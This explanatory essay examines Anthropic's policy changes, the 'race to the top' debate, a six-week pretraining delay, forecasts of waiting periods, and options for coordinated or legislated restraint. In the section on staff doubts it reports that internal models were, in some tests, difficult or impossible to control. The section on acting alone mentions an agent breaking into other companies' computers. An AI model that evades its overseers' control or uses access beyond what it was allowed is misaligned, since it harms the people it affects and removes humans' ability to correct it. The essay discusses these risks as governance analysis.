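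By this standard, Anthropic's reasons for version 3 are mixed. It had learned that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, but version 2.2 already dealt with inconclusive tests by assuming the worst. Anthropic also writes that when it wrote the original policy, it already recognised that it probably couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards, and they were not. The lack of government help is a real change in circumstances, but a promise to hold back is most valuable when nobody else is holding back.

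To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly and before reaching the higher levels. Its later amendments have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external reviews. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

The current policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research could soon provide a clearer test. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if overall capabilities progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. In July the company specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR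 reported on 5 November that Anthropic's development was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

METR's estimate relies on scores on well-specified tests, so it doesn't prove that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to check. But crossing the threshold would trigger stricter rules on external review and delay. If Anthropic redefines the threshold again before saying whether METR's finding meets it, outsiders will have good reason to think the company did so because the threshold was about to apply.

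### The race to the top

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes to make its rivals compete on safety as well by showing that a leading company can develop AI responsibly. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes an essay in which Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in those practices.

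Amodei thinks holding back works only for a company at the frontier. In October he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, he estimated that holding Mythos back for four months had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

Some evidence suggests that one company's safety commitments can influence its competitors. Anthropic adopted its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In September 2026 Amodei offered independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to letting evaluators in too, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

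Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, and that this encourages others to race. He adds that a company could set an example on safety from second place. This is a good objection to Amodei's account, because recruits and customers can admire a careful company whose models are slightly behind the best, but a company far behind would have less influence. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), goes further, arguing that if a company that worries about AI builds it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too.

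Anthropic's documented influence on its rivals mostly concerns policies, filters and access for evaluators. None of these examples shows a rival giving up a profitable model because Anthropic had done so. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra came from concerns its own researchers raised. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for developing AI carefully than for developing it as fast as the leader.

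### Exaggerated warnings and the fear of helping China

Others think Anthropic is too cautious, or only pretending to be. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning the company was frightening people into passing rules that would favour it. Albergotti, who reported the dispute for Semafor, concluded that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings.

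Even an insincere warning could be true, and outsiders can examine the rules to see whom they favour. Audits and risk assessments tend to burden small companies more than large ones, which supports Sacks's argument. But Amodei has also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. That would mainly restrain the companies with the strongest models, including his own.

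Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) notes that Huang publicly rebuked Amodei over a call for limits on chip exports to China. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers make it safer by working in the open. Neither man is a neutral judge, because Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China and Anthropic might profit from some regulation.

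President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both sides have something to object to in Amodei's plan, which would slow American laboratories but also restrict China's access to advanced chips and make it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models.

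How much a slowdown would help China depends on how long it lasts. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a six-week delay set American companies back by six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead, while a two-year pause would use up all of it. Delay has other drawbacks. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's proposal, covered how many cancer cures an eighteen-month pause might postpone.

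The warnings are also disputed. Mother Jones reports that some prominent researchers now fear a disaster within months, but most people who worry about such extreme risks still think they are more likely a few years away. A company that holds back because of a forecast should therefore state what would change its mind, as it would for any other refusal.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

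The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. It released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator inside the company could settle this by comparing the planned dates with the computing records.

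The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the six-week delay in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

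The group expects more from rules on how companies use new models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The estimates below are all highly uncertain. They assume that a company keeps up the shorter wait throughout a period of rapid progress, and that the longer wait applies to every improvement from January 2027.

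| Waiting period | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is roughly right, the pretraining delay gives safety researchers little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also helps China little. The delay could still be worthwhile because the model doesn't measure the benefit of better security, which protects weights from theft regardless of the pace of research.

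### Doubts among the companies' own staff

A week before the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026, for Axios) reported on debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and, in some tests, difficult or impossible to control. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

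OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The account relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand. But the account weakens the claim that a rival will soon release an equally powerful model, because staff at both leading companies have similar doubts. Each company may be hurrying partly because it can't see that the other is hesitating. Even with these doubts, the companies still compete over internal deployment, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

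### Acting alone, by agreement or under a law

A company can hold back a system immediately and without anyone's permission. This works best against dangers from its own system, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, because withdrawing the agent removes that danger whatever rivals do. Misuse is hardest to prevent this way when a rival's model makes it equally easy. Unilateral restraint can also end as soon as the company's leaders or investors change their minds.

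An agreement can reduce the fear of falling behind. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways to pace AI development deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

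Amodei's September plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The companies would also need something to measure, and Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies could more easily verify limits on actions, such as a ban on using a new model for research during a waiting period.

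A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and it removes the excuse that a domestic rival will do the same. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, and some of the bills on prior approval would partly provide that power. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. But laws take time to pass, and a badly chosen threshold can stop harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Legislators can reduce the threshold problem by specifying in the law who must comply and letting an agency update the technical tests.

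An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years and verify that neither cheats. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Lifland wants American companies to pause now to show China that they are serious. He would have them resume only if negotiations fail and China is determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

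They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year of extra work would be enough, the United States might be able to finish it before China catches up, with only domestic rules. If it would take many years, as Lifland believes, no American company or law can provide enough time without China's cooperation.
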